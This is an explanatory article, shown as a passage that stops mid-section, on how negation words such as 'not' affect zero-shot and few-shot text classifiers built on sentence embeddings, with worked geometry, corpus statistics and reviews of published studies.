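# Negation and sentence-embedding classifiers: how words such as "not" affect zero-shot and few-shot text classification

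## How classifiers are built on sentence encoders, and what negation asks of them

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. News sites use it to file articles by topic, banks to route customers' questions, and shops to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The traditional approach needs a large collection of examples labelled by hand. Classifiers built on a sentence encoder can work with few or none. A sentence encoder is a neural network, already trained on large amounts of general text, that maps a whole sentence to a fixed-length list of numbers. Zero-shot classification uses the encoder to assign labels from their descriptions, with no labelled examples of the task. Few-shot classification learns from a few labelled examples per class, often between 8 and 64.

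Negation is a weak point of these methods. Many encoders turn "I am happy with this phone" and "I am not happy with this phone" into nearly the same list of numbers, so a classifier that works from those numbers may call both reviews positive. Whether it does depends partly on how it converts the numbers into a label, which varies among the common designs.

### Embeddings and how encoders learn them

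The list of numbers is the sentence's embedding. Mathematically it is a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Among the 38 models that Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared on 22 English classification datasets, the embeddings run from 384 numbers to 4,096. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. The information lies in where vectors sit relative to one another, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity:

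cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, and the models that followed it produce one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Pooling then merges these vectors into one for the whole sentence. *DefSent* (2021) lists the three usual ways to do this: take the vector of a special token at the start of the sentence, average all the token vectors, or keep the largest value in each dimension. After pooling, "not" no longer has its own vector, which is partly why the sentence vector can fail to reflect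 a negation.

Pooled vectors from BERT make poor sentence embeddings unless the model is trained for that purpose. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained two copies of BERT with identical weights on pairs of sentences, with each copy encoding one sentence. The new model could encode each sentence once and compare the stored vectors, which cut the time needed to find the most similar pair in a collection from 65 hours with plain BERT to about 5 seconds.

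Their training pairs came from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The hypothesis is an entailment if the premise makes it clearly true, a contradiction if the premise makes it clearly false, and neutral if it could be either. *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the premise "The EU has betrayed its partners during the negotiations on Sunday", which entails "The EU is not trustworthy". Crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses in the large NLI datasets and were instructed to make each one true, false or undecided given its premise.

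Later encoders rely mostly on contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, describe a typical recipe from OpenAI. They took neighbouring passages on the internet as matching pairs and processed thousands of pairs at a time in a batch. For a text xᵢ with its true partner yᵢ, the loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is

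lossᵢ = −log [ exp(t · cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(t · cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over every y in the batch and t is a scale that the model learns. The loss is small when the true partner is far more similar to xᵢ than any other text in the batch. They also computed it in the other direction, from y to x, and averaged the two.

Almost all the other texts in such a batch are about different subjects, so a model can greatly reduce the loss by matching subject matter. The loss separates a review from its negation only if the batch contains both. NLI data can supply such pairs. When Neelakantan and colleagues trained their models further on NLI datasets, they used entailments as matches and contradictions as explicit non-matches. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that a statement and its negation are close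 in content but convey opposite information, which fits badly with this kind of objective.

### Comparing a text with label descriptions

Suppose a shop wants to label the review "I am not happy with this phone" as positive or negative and has no labelled examples. It writes a sentence for each label, "This text is positive" and "This text is negative". The encoder turns the review into a vector x and the two label sentences into vectors p and n. The classifier computes cos(x, p) and cos(x, n) and outputs the label with the higher value. Researchers call this design a bi-encoder because the encoder processes text and label separately. It is fast because the shop encodes the label sentences once and then needs only one encoder pass per review, however many labels there are.

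A little algebra shows what negation has to do here. Scale all vectors to length 1, so that cosine similarity is simply the dot product. The review comes out positive when x · p > x · n, which is the same as

x · (p − n) > 0

So the rule depends only on the direction from the "negative" description to the "positive" one, p − n. Let x be the vector of "I am happy with this phone" and x + δ the vector of the negated review. The word "not" changes the score by δ · (p − n), and the label flips only if that change is negative and larger in size than the happy review's original score. A large δ has no effect on the score if it is perpendicular to p − n, while a small δ can flip the label if it points from p toward n and the original score was close to zero. The similarity between a sentence and its negation, which many studies measure, therefore does not determine how a classifier will label them.

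The wording of the labels also matters because it determines p − n. *Empowering Sentence Encoders with Prompting and Label Retrieval for Zero-shot Text Classification* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses "It was great." and "It was terrible." as labels and illustrates the method with the review "Not worth a red cent.", whose meaning depends on its first word. If a label description itself contains a negation, such as "This text is not positive", the encoder can fail on the label as well as on the text.

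Matching texts to label names is older than neural sentence encoders. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, trace it to the "dataless classification" of 2008, which placed texts and labels in a common space and picked the label with the highest matching score. Later work used word embeddings and then sentence encoders. In an example from software engineering in *Zero-Shot Learning for Requirements Classification* (Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao, 2023), a requirement about secure authentication scores 0.86 against the label "security" and 0.25 against "usability". Mishandling negation does much less harm with topic labels like these than with sentiment labels, because a requirement about security is still about security if it contains a "not".

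### Training a head on a few examples

If the shop has some labelled reviews, it can replace the label sentences with a small trained model, the classification head. The usual choice is logistic regression. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, and the head learns a weight vector w and a constant b from the embeddings of the labelled reviews. For a new review with embedding x it outputs

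P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

and the label is positive when this probability exceeds one half. The form is the same as before, a dot product with a single direction, except that the direction now comes from examples instead of from two label sentences. Inserting "not" changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of positive and negative) by exactly w · δ. A head can thus pick up a negation that barely moves the vector, provided that w is large along the right direction.

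Whether w ends up that way depends on the examples. Many different directions can separate sixteen labelled reviews in a space of 768 dimensions, and if none of the reviews contains a negation, the training data doesn't determine w · δ. With plenty of examples, the head does well on ordinary text. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, Neelakantan and colleagues reached 95.7% accuracy with a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, against 89.1% when they compared the same embeddings with label sentences. Researchers had used such classifiers, called "linear probes", for years to test embedding quality.

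*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, which also trains the encoder. Suppose the shop has 8 positive and 8 negative reviews. For each class, SetFit draws R random pairs of reviews from within the class and gives them the target 1, then draws R pairs that join a review from the class with one from another class and gives them the target 0. With the paper's setting of R = 20 and two classes, that makes 80 pairs. Although there are only 16 reviews, they can form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 distinct pairs. SetFit then adjusts the encoder so that the cosine similarity of each pair moves towards its target. It encodes the original 16 reviews with the adjusted encoder and fits a logistic-regression head to these encodings. A new review passes through the adjusted encoder and then the head.

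The method became popular because it needs little data. Tunstall and colleagues found that with 8 examples per class, it scored on average 19.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning of a language model three times its size. With 64 examples per class, the lead shrank to 5.6 points.

SetFit's pairing step can, in principle, correct an encoder that gives too little weight to "not". If "I love this phone" is a positive example and "I am not happy with this phone" a negative one, SetFit may pair them with a target of 0 and push their vectors apart, even though both concern a phone. But it can learn only from the examples it has, so a set of 16 reviews in which every unhappy customer wrote "terrible" or "broken" would teach it nothing about negation.

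### Testing entailment with a cross-encoder

The remaining design, the cross-encoder, takes the text and label together in one pass and outputs a score for the pair, rather than comparing vectors. It needs no labelled examples of the task. An NLI cross-encoder treats the review as the premise and the label sentence as the hypothesis, and tests whether "I am not happy with this phone" entails "This text is positive". Since every token of the hypothesis can interact with every token of the review, the model can compare "positive" directly with "not happy".

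The network produces three raw scores for each pair, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Aarab combines them into a single number, the log-odds of entailment against the other two:

s = ℓ_ent − log(e^ℓ_neut + e^ℓ_contra)

In an invented example, "This text is positive" scores −2 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 3 for contradiction. Then s = −2 − log(1 + 20.1) ≈ −5.0, a probability of under 1%. "This text is negative" scores 3, 0 and −2, so s ≈ 2.9, a probability of about 95%. The classifier outputs the label with the highest s, here "negative". It needs one pass per label, so a task with 77 labels, such as the banking questions in Aarab's benchmark, takes 77 passes for every text.

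Yin and colleagues proposed this method in 2019, using templates such as "this text is about" and "this text expresses" that a label name completes. They reasoned that people classify in much the same way, by forming a statement about the text and asking whether it is true. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed", as Laurer and colleagues did four years later. The classifier therefore doesn't distinguish a label that the text contradicts from one that the text merely fails to support, and it picks the label it rates as most entailed. If the labels are joy, sadness and anger, the negated text "I am not happy" rules out joy but strictly entails neither of the others.

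Laurer and colleagues also found that a model trained only on NLI data was weak on tasks with many classes, so they added 28 ordinary classification datasets, rewritten with hypotheses such as "This app review text expresses positive sentiment". Performance on tasks outside the training data rose by 9.4% on average. Emotion classification also uses hypotheses of this kind. In *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification...*, Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) tested seven phrasings of the hypothesis, including the emotion name alone, "This person feels" plus the emotion, and a dictionary definition of the emotion.

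Rerankers can also work as classifiers. Search engines use them to reorder results by scoring how relevant each document is to a query. For classification, the text takes the place of the query and the label sentences take the place of the documents. Most rerankers are cross-encoders. In one recent type, the score is the probability a language model gives to "yes" relative to "no" when prompted with whether a document fits the query.

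All of these designs predate 2025, and progress since then has come mainly from the models used in them. Aarab's comparison gave every model the same label sentences, and the largest reranker scored highest, ahead of the best embedding model and the best NLI cross-encoder. But those scores are averages over whole datasets, so a classifier can score well while failing on the negated texts.

### Forms of negation

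Linguists call a negating word or word part a cue, and the part of the sentence it applies to its scope. Cues take several forms, any of which can appear in a phone review.

| Form | Typical cues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | not, no, never, nothing, without | I am **not** happy with this phone |
| Contraction | n't | This phone is**n't** good |
| Affix | un-, in-, dis-, non-, -less | I am **un**happy with this phone |
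| Several words | no longer, by no means, not at all | I am **no longer** happy with this phone |
| Implicit | fail, lack, refuse, deny | This phone **fails** to impress |

The forms pose different problems. "Unhappy" is a common word that appears often in an encoder's training data, whereas the encoder must work out the meaning of "not happy" from its parts. Contractions split into different tokens from the full form, and people writing online often drop the apostrophe. A simple search for negative affixes finds false matches such as "wireless", which ends in "-less" but isn't a complaint. Papers also differ on what counts as negation. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) groups cues into syntactic ("never"), morphological ("un-") and lexical ("deny"), while Petcu and colleagues add exclusions such as "besides" and "except", and antonym pairs such as "fast" and "slow". A test that only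 inserts "not" into sentences covers only one of the forms in the table.

The scope of a negation cue is the part of the sentence that the cue reverses. In "The movie is not great but absolutely unmissable", an example from *Understanding Negations in Information Processing* (2017), the scope ends at "but", and the sentence as a whole is praise. In "I love that this phone does not overheat", the scope covers only the overheating. The scope often contains a focus, the part that the speaker means to deny. In "I did not buy this phone for the camera", the focus is "for the camera", and the writer did buy the phone. A classifier that identified every cue but misjudged its scope would still mislabel all three sentences.

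Double negation is harder still. In classical logic two negations cancel, so "not unhappy" should equal "happy", but in ordinary speech it usually means something weaker. Petcu and colleagues discuss litotes, or understatement by way of a negative, as when "Not bad!" is a muted form of "Good!" and "I don't dislike cars" falls short of liking them. Some dialects also use two cues for one negation, as in "I ain't got no complaints". For a classifier with only the labels positive and negative, "I am not unhappy with this phone" has no certain right answer, and the people who label test data may disagree about it.

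### Two opposite errors

A classifier can mishandle negation in two ways, which need different remedies. In negation insensitivity, the encoder tends to give a sentence and its negation nearly the same vector, so the classifier treats "not happy" like "happy". In the negation shortcut, the classifier tends to treat a cue such as "not" as evidence for one label, whatever the cue negates. In sentiment classification that label is usually "negative", and in NLI it is "contradiction".

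The following reviews show how the errors differ. The last two columns give the output of two extreme classifiers, one that ignores the negation cue and one that outputs "negative" whenever it finds a cue.

| Review | Correct label | Cue has no effect | Any cue means negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am not happy with this phone | negative | positive | negative |
| This phone is great and does not overheat | positive | positive | negative |
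| This phone is not bad | positive | negative | negative |

The shortcut classifier would score perfectly on a test made only of sentences like "I am not happy with this phone." Both classifiers get sentences like "This phone is not bad" wrong, but they give the same answer for different reasons, so these sentences cannot distinguish them. A sound test needs minimal pairs (two texts that differ only in the negation) in which the label flips, along with texts in which a negation cue is present but the label does not change. The usual summary figure, the accuracy drop on negated inputs, is the accuracy on affirmative texts minus the accuracy on their negated counterparts. It measures the size of the loss, but shows which error caused it only if the test separates these cases.

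"Sensitive to negation" can mean two things in this field. Some authors use it to praise an encoder whose vector moves when a "not" appears, while others use it for a classifier whose accuracy suffers from negation. The reader has to check which is meant, and also how much movement an author counts as enough. Alhoshan and colleagues write that older static word vectors map "This is not about usability" close to its affirmative, whereas transformer models (the family to which BERT belongs) give the two sentences different vectors because their meanings are opposite. But a transformer gives different vectors to almost any two sentences. Classification depends on the size of the difference and its direction relative to the labels.

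## Corpus evidence: how negation changes sentiment and emotion in real text, and how often it occurs

Readers' understanding of negated phrases determines how far, and in which direction, "not" should move a classifier's score. For English, detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of about 11,800 sentences from film reviews. Annotators rated each sentence and every phrase within it on a 25-step scale from very negative to very positive. The treebank therefore has separate ratings for "good" and "not good", and the difference between them is the effect of the negation. SST-2 is a two-class version of the same data.

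### How "not" changes the sentiment of a phrase

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, extracted 2,261 pairs from the treebank, each made up of a negator ("not", "no", "never" or a combination such as "didn't") and the phrase it modifies. They used the pairs to test two rules that sentiment software had relied on. Let s(w) be the rating of a phrase w on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, with 0 as neutral. The reversal rule flips the sign:

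s(not w) = −s(w)

The shifting rule moves the rating by a constant amount C towards the opposite side:

s(not w) = s(w) − sign(s(w)) · C

The shifting and reversal rules can give different labels. For example, "is never" shifted ratings by 0.26 on average. Shifting a phrase rated +0.4 by that amount gives +0.14, which is still mildly positive, while reversal gives −0.4. For a phrase rated +0.1, both results are negative, −0.16 with shifting and −0.1 with reversal.

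Zhu and colleagues kept 416 pairs for testing. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and human ratings, on a scale of length 1.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reversal | 0.148 |
| Shift by one constant | 0.145 |
| Separate constants for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases | 0.139 |
| Neural network that also reads the words of the phrase | 0.110 |
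| The same network, given the human rating of the phrase as well | 0.106 |

Each of the treebank's five sentiment classes covers 0.2 of the scale, so the two simple rules are off by almost three quarters of a class. Using separate constants helps a little. For four of the five most common negators, the size of the shift differed significantly between positive and negative phrases, so "not good" and "not bad" are not symmetric. Most of the improvement comes from taking the phrase itself into account. Some of that gain may come from memorization, since the error with separate constants fell from 0.139 to 0.122 when Zhu and colleagues let the method look up phrases from its training data.

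In ordinary usage, "not alive" means dead, but "not tall" need not mean short. The line between negators and other words is also vague, because "barely", "unlikely" and "superficial" shifted ratings about as much as some true negators did.

A classifier with only two labels needs just the correct side of neutral, not the exact rating. In the notation of the previous section, "not" changes its score by δ · (p − n). Even for this classifier, these results show that an encoder can't handle negation correctly by adding the same δ whenever "not" appears. With this negation shortcut, the score would fall by the same amount for "good" and for "bad", so "not bad" would come out more negative than "bad". A correct encoder has to move "good" towards the negative description and "bad" towards the positive one, by amounts that depend on the phrase.

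### Why emotion is harder than sentiment

Emotions do not form pairs of opposites as "positive" and "negative" do, so ruling one out does not necessarily imply another. Someone who is "not afraid" may feel nothing in particular.

Negation changed the emotion in 459 of 485 posts (94.6%) from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. A native speaker of Chinese searched the posts of 100 authors for emotion words directly after one of the two main negators, *bu* and *mei*, and labelled the emotion before and after negation. Five volunteers then reviewed the labels, and the 485 posts are those on which at least three of them agreed.

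| Emotion | Posts where the word alone expresses it | Posts where it is the result of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 206 | 56 |
| Sadness | 78 | 149 |
| Anger | 100 | 17 |
| Fear | 94 | 29 |
| Surprise | 7 | 0 |
| Neutral | – | 208 |

Negated emotion words most often expressed no emotion. *Bu shengqi*, "not angry", usually just denies anger. The main exception was words for everyday happiness, which mostly expressed sadness when negated. *Bu kaixin* works like the English "unhappy", whereas *bu xingfen*, "not excited", is neutral. *Bu gaoxing*, "not happy", expressed anger in some posts and sadness in others, and only the context showed which. A few words have no neutral middle, so *bu fangxin*, "not reassured", means "worried".

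The emotion stayed the same in 26 posts. Double negation, rhetorical questions and irony explain many of these. One writer complained about dozens of failed photographs and then added "I am not mad at all", meaning the opposite.

The proportions may not carry over to English. Almost all the posts used *bu*, which can mean either "not" or "un-", and the search missed negators further from the emotion word. The volunteers also saw the first annotator's label before judging it, which tends to raise agreement. Still, the same range of outcomes is easy to find in English, and it is a problem for any classifier whose only labels are joy, sadness, anger and fear. None of those labels would be right for 208 of the 485 posts (43%), but a classifier that outputs the highest-scoring label has to choose one.

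### How often negation occurs, and how often it decides the label

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, counted negations in eight popular datasets. They trained a program to detect negation cues, including affixes such as "im-" and verbs such as "deny", and ran it on every sentence. In SST-2, 16.0% of the sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English, measured on online reviews, conversations and books.

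They then read the negated examples in the validation data, which is set aside for checking models, and asked whether removing the negation would change the correct answer. In SST-2, the answer would stay the same in 63% of cases. A review that complains of a film's "unrelenting wretchedness" is negative with or without the prefix, and one that recommends a film to "anyone unfamiliar with" its subject is positive either way. Removing words such as "not" and "never" would change the label in 42.3% of cases, compared with 23% for affixes such as "un-".

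Finally, they trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on each dataset and compared its scores. The table shows five of the eight datasets. The scores are macro-F1, except for STS-B, where the score is the correlation between predicted and human similarity ratings. F1 combines how many of a class's texts the model finds with how many of its predictions for that class are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes. The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of examples that Hossain and colleagues read.

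| Dataset | Task | Sentences with negation | Negated examples where the negation makes no difference | Score without negation | Score where negation decides | Deciding examples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 16.0% | 63% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 97 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 101 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are paraphrases | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 26 |
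| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 20 |
| STS-B | Sentence similarity | 7.1% | 95.6% | 0.92 | 0.57 | 10 |

On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 0.93 on negated sentences overall, almost the same as on the others. It was weaker only on sentences whose label depends on the negation. It scored 0.95 where the negation made no difference to the label, so there is little evidence that it treated every "not" as a sign of a negative review. RoBERTa was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, whereas a zero-shot or few-shot classifier has few or none to correct its errors. The size of the gap is uncertain, since a score from 97 sentences can easily be off by seven points. The STS-B figure is based on about ten pairs, so it shows little more than that a problem exists.

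STS-B is also a standard test of sentence encoders, but negation changes the right answer in so few of its pairs that an encoder could ignore "not" and still score well. The datasets used to train many NLI classifiers have a similar weakness. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that negation is rarer than it should be in NLI benchmarks and that a model can often ignore it and still give the right answer.

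The 16.0% figure for SST-2 covers the whole dataset, including a large training set made up mostly of short phrases cut from the reviews. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco found negation in 263 of the 872 validation sentences (30%), so full sentences in SST-2 contain about as much negation as ordinary English. None of the eight datasets is an emotion dataset, so the rate of negation in emotion data has to be extrapolated. Comments and tweets probably resemble the reviews and conversations in the general English sample.

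### Why the overall score hides the failure

The effect on a benchmark score is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of negated texts, a0 the accuracy on affirmative texts and a1 the accuracy on negated ones. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · a0 + p · a1

With p = 0.15, a0 = 0.90 and a1 = 0.55, the overall accuracy is 0.765 + 0.0825 = 0.8475. The classifier gets nearly half of the negated texts wrong, yet its overall accuracy is only about five points below its accuracy on affirmative texts. Someone who sees only the overall figure cannot tell this classifier from one that is right on 85% of both kinds of text.

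Average accuracy can rank classifiers in the wrong order for a user who cares about negation. A classifier with a0 = 0.91 and a1 = 0.55 scores 0.856 overall. One with a0 = 0.88 and a1 = 0.70 scores 0.853, although it makes a third fewer errors on negated texts.

Negation decides the label in about 97 of the 872 SST-2 validation sentences, or 11%. Suppose a classifier ignores every negation cue and is otherwise right 90% of the time. On that 11%, it treats each sentence as if the negation were absent, so it is right only when it would have misclassified the affirmative version, which happens 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.89 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.10 ≈ 0.81, nine points below 90%. A classifier that ignores only some cues loses less accuracy.

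The same classifier would score about 0.60 on all 263 negated sentences, because the negation makes no difference in most of them. An accuracy as low as 0.55 on negated texts is therefore unlikely on natural data. It is more likely in tests where the experimenter edits the inputs so that the negation determines the label.

### What error analyses of zero-shot classifiers have found

Reading a classifier's errors can reveal problems that don't show in its average score. Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, examined the errors of several kinds of zero-shot classifier on seven datasets of writing about software, including app reviews, GitHub comments and posts on the question site Stack Overflow. They tested bi-encoders, NLI cross-encoders, a model that judges whether each label is true of a text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model now several generations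 old.

The error analysis covered the 68 test texts, out of 1,917, that nine combinations of model and label wording all got wrong. The two researchers sorted these separately into an existing set of categories, with moderate agreement, and then settled their differences. They attributed 41 of the errors to subjective annotation, meaning that people would disagree about the label, and 15 to "polar facts", neutral statements of a good or bad situation. They attributed six to politeness, three to figurative language and three to reports of other people's opinions. When they added fine-tuned models and kept only the errors that every system shared, 19 texts remained, 14 of which they attributed to subjective annotation.

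Negation was not one of the categories, so the analysis could not count it as a cause. The example given of a polar fact, "this doesn't work", depends on a negation for its meaning. The analysis also covered only shared errors, so it missed mistakes that only one design makes. The nine combinations included a RoBERTa model, already trained on the sentiment of tweets, that classified by comparing embeddings. With its best label wording it made 421 errors, the great majority of which were not among the 68 shared errors. If it misclassified a text containing "not happy" and GPT-3.5 Turbo classified it correctly, the analysis left that text out.

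The study's labels do show a different sign of trouble with negation. For most of their label wordings, Alfayez and Binkhonain described the neutral class by negating the descriptions of the other two. A short version used the words "positive" and "negative", and a long version replaced them with lists of emotion words, 26 for the positive class alone. The next table shows the accuracy of the tweet-trained model with each version. The last column gives the highest accuracy a classifier could reach without ever outputting "neutral", calculated from the number of neutral texts in each dataset.

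| Dataset | Neutral class? | Short descriptions | Long lists | Limit if "neutral" never comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira issue comments | no | 0.93 | 0.93 | – |
| Gitter chat messages | no | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |
| GitHub comments | yes | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Stack Overflow posts | yes | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Reviews of programming interfaces | yes | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The long lists did no harm where the labels were only positive and negative. Where there was a neutral class, accuracy fell to just below the limit, as expected if the classifier almost never chose "neutral". An encoder that ignores negation would behave this way. It would place "neither joy nor anger" near joy and anger, so most texts would lie closer to one of the plain descriptions. An NLI cross-encoder showed the same pattern when the descriptions combined sentiment with emotion words such as "joy" and "anger",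 scoring 0.52, 0.56 and 0.22 on the last three datasets. Negated labels do not always fail, though, as the tweet-trained model did better with the short negated description than with the single word "neutral", which scored 0.61 on GitHub comments and 0.69 on Stack Overflow posts. Long word lists may also describe neutral texts badly for reasons unrelated to negation.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares five zero-shot systems with fine-tuned encoders on ten social media datasets in five languages. Three of the five are decision models, which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. The three best zero-shot systems scored on average about one macro-F1 point below an encoder trained on the same dataset. The paper's hypotheses concern fine-tuning, transfer between datasets, the decision format and prompt wording,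 but not negation. It reports scores for each dataset and each emotion without separating negated texts from the rest.

The choice of labels also removes some of the hardest cases. Piccolo and colleagues reduced every dataset to joy, sadness, anger and fear, which meant discarding the neutral comments in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. If annotators had marked "I'm not angry about it" as neutral, the comment would be missing from the test, and a system that classifies such comments as anger would not score any lower. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, trained simple classifiers on the frozen embeddings of twelve encoders and kept neutral as one of seven classes, so the same mistake lowers the score on their version of GoEmotions.

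## Why a single vector can lose a negation

A zero-shot classifier mislabels "I am not happy with this phone" when adding "not" doesn't move the review's vector far enough in the right direction to change the sign of the score. The more similar the vectors of a sentence and its negation are, the smaller this movement can be.

### How far a negation can move the score

As before, x is the vector of the happy review, x + δ that of its negation, and p and n those of the two label sentences, all of length 1. Call the happy review's score, x · (p − n), its margin, m. The negated review then scores

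(x + δ) · (p − n) = m + δ · (p − n)

so the label flips only if δ · (p − n) is below −m. By the cosine formula, with θ as the angle between the two vectors,

δ · (p − n) = ‖δ‖ ‖p − n‖ cos θ

Both lengths can be computed from cosine similarities, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) for any two vectors of length 1. If the review and its negation have a similarity of 0.95 and the two label sentences have a similarity of 0.85, then ‖δ‖ = √0.10 ≈ 0.316 and ‖p − n‖ = √0.30 ≈ 0.548. Their product is 0.173, so "not" can lower the score by at most 0.173, and only if δ points exactly in the direction from p to n. If the margin is 0.14, the label flips only when cos θ is below −0.14 / 0.173 ≈ −0.81, which means that δ is within about 36 degrees of that direction. If the margin is 0.20, the label cannot flip whatever the direction of δ, because the margin exceeds 0.173.

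The table repeats the calculation for other similarities, with the same labels and the same margin of 0.14.

| Similarity of sentence and negation | Length of δ | Largest possible change in score | Size of cos θ needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.077 | impossible |
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.173 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.447 | 0.245 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.632 | 0.346 | 0.40 |

High similarity therefore makes a flip hard but not impossible. An alignment of 0.81 is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with p − n, which would change the score by only 0.006. The label of a clearly positive review will therefore flip only if the encoder has learned in training to move negated sentences along the direction that separates the labels. Reviews with margins close to zero flip much more easily. At a similarity of 0.95, an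 alignment of 0.06 is enough to flip a review with a margin of 0.01.

Choosing label sentences that lie further apart doesn't help by itself, because doubling the length of p − n doubles both the effect of "not" and the margin. A new label wording can help by aligning p − n more closely with δ. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by experiment, arguing that cosine similarity need not reflect what a sentence embedding encodes. Negation is among its test tasks.

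### What a trained head can add

For a few-shot head with weights w, "not" changes the log-odds by w · δ, where δ is the change in the embedding. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for how favourable the wording is and one for negation, so that "happy" is (0.3, 0) and "not happy" is (0.3, 0.3). A head with weights (10, 0) gives both reviews log-odds of 3, or a 95% probability of "positive". A head with weights (10, −20) gives "not happy" log-odds of 3 − 6 = −3, or 5%. Both heads receive the same embeddings, and their weights determine whether the negation affects the prediction.

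The head can learn such a weight only if the training examples include negation. Logistic regression normally includes a penalty on large weights, which makes w a weighted sum of the training embeddings. With sixteen reviews, w is therefore confined to a subspace of at most 16 dimensions in the 768-dimensional embedding space. In the simplified example, if no training review contains a negation, the second number is zero in all of them and the second weight stays at exactly zero. In a real encoder, where negation has no coordinate of its own, w · δ would depend on which sixteen reviews happened to be in the training set.

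Examples with negation solve only part of the problem. Let "bad" be (−0.3, 0) and "not bad" be (−0.3, 0.3). The head that learned to handle "not happy" gives "bad" log-odds of −3 and "not bad" −9, which is the negation shortcut. No other weights would do better, as long as "not" adds the same δ to every sentence. Write f for the log-odds. Then

f(happy) + f(not bad) = f(bad) + f(not happy)

because both sides add up the same vectors. Correct labels would make the left side positive and the right side negative, so no linear head can get all four right. The same holds for the zero-shot rule, which is also linear. A head on frozen embeddings can therefore succeed only if the encoder already moves "happy" and "bad" in different directions, whereas SetFit could create that difference.

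### Why the movement may be small or misdirected

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why δ is often too short or points the wrong way: pooling, the training objective and the training data.

Pooling dilutes the contribution of each token. Suppose a sentence has T tokens whose vectors average to μ, and the added word "not" has the vector v. If the other tokens' vectors stayed the same, average pooling would give

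μ + (v − μ) / (T + 1)

so "not" would have a weight of one seventh in a seven-token review and one forty-first in a review of 41 tokens. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for longer texts. Under idealised pooling, the vector of a text lies within the convex hull of its sentences' vectors, meaning that it is some weighted average of them. The more the sentences differ in meaning, the further the text's vector lies from them on average. The pattern also held in an experiment that joined ten sentences into one text and encoded the result. A single negated sentence in a long review would lose influence in the same way.

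But the formula overstates the loss, because each token's vector in a transformer depends on the tokens around it, so a "not" changes its neighbours' vectors too. Averaging also can't be the whole explanation. CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and captions into one space, uses the vector of a single token at the end of the caption instead of an average, yet it handles negation badly. *SimCSE* (2021), a paper on contrastive training, found that the choice of pooling made little difference once the encoder had trained on labelled pairs, but it measured this on STS-B, where negation rarely changes the right answer.

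A more general explanation is the training objective, which an encoder can mostly satisfy by matching subject matter. *JCSE* (2023), a study of Japanese sentence encoders, found evidence that nouns have the most influence on similarity. For pairs of sentences labelled as relevant to each other, it searched for the word whose removal most reduced their cosine similarity. On all three datasets, this was far more often a noun than any other kind of word. The study then swapped nouns to create contradictory sentences for training, which gives an encoder more training on nouns and none on "not".

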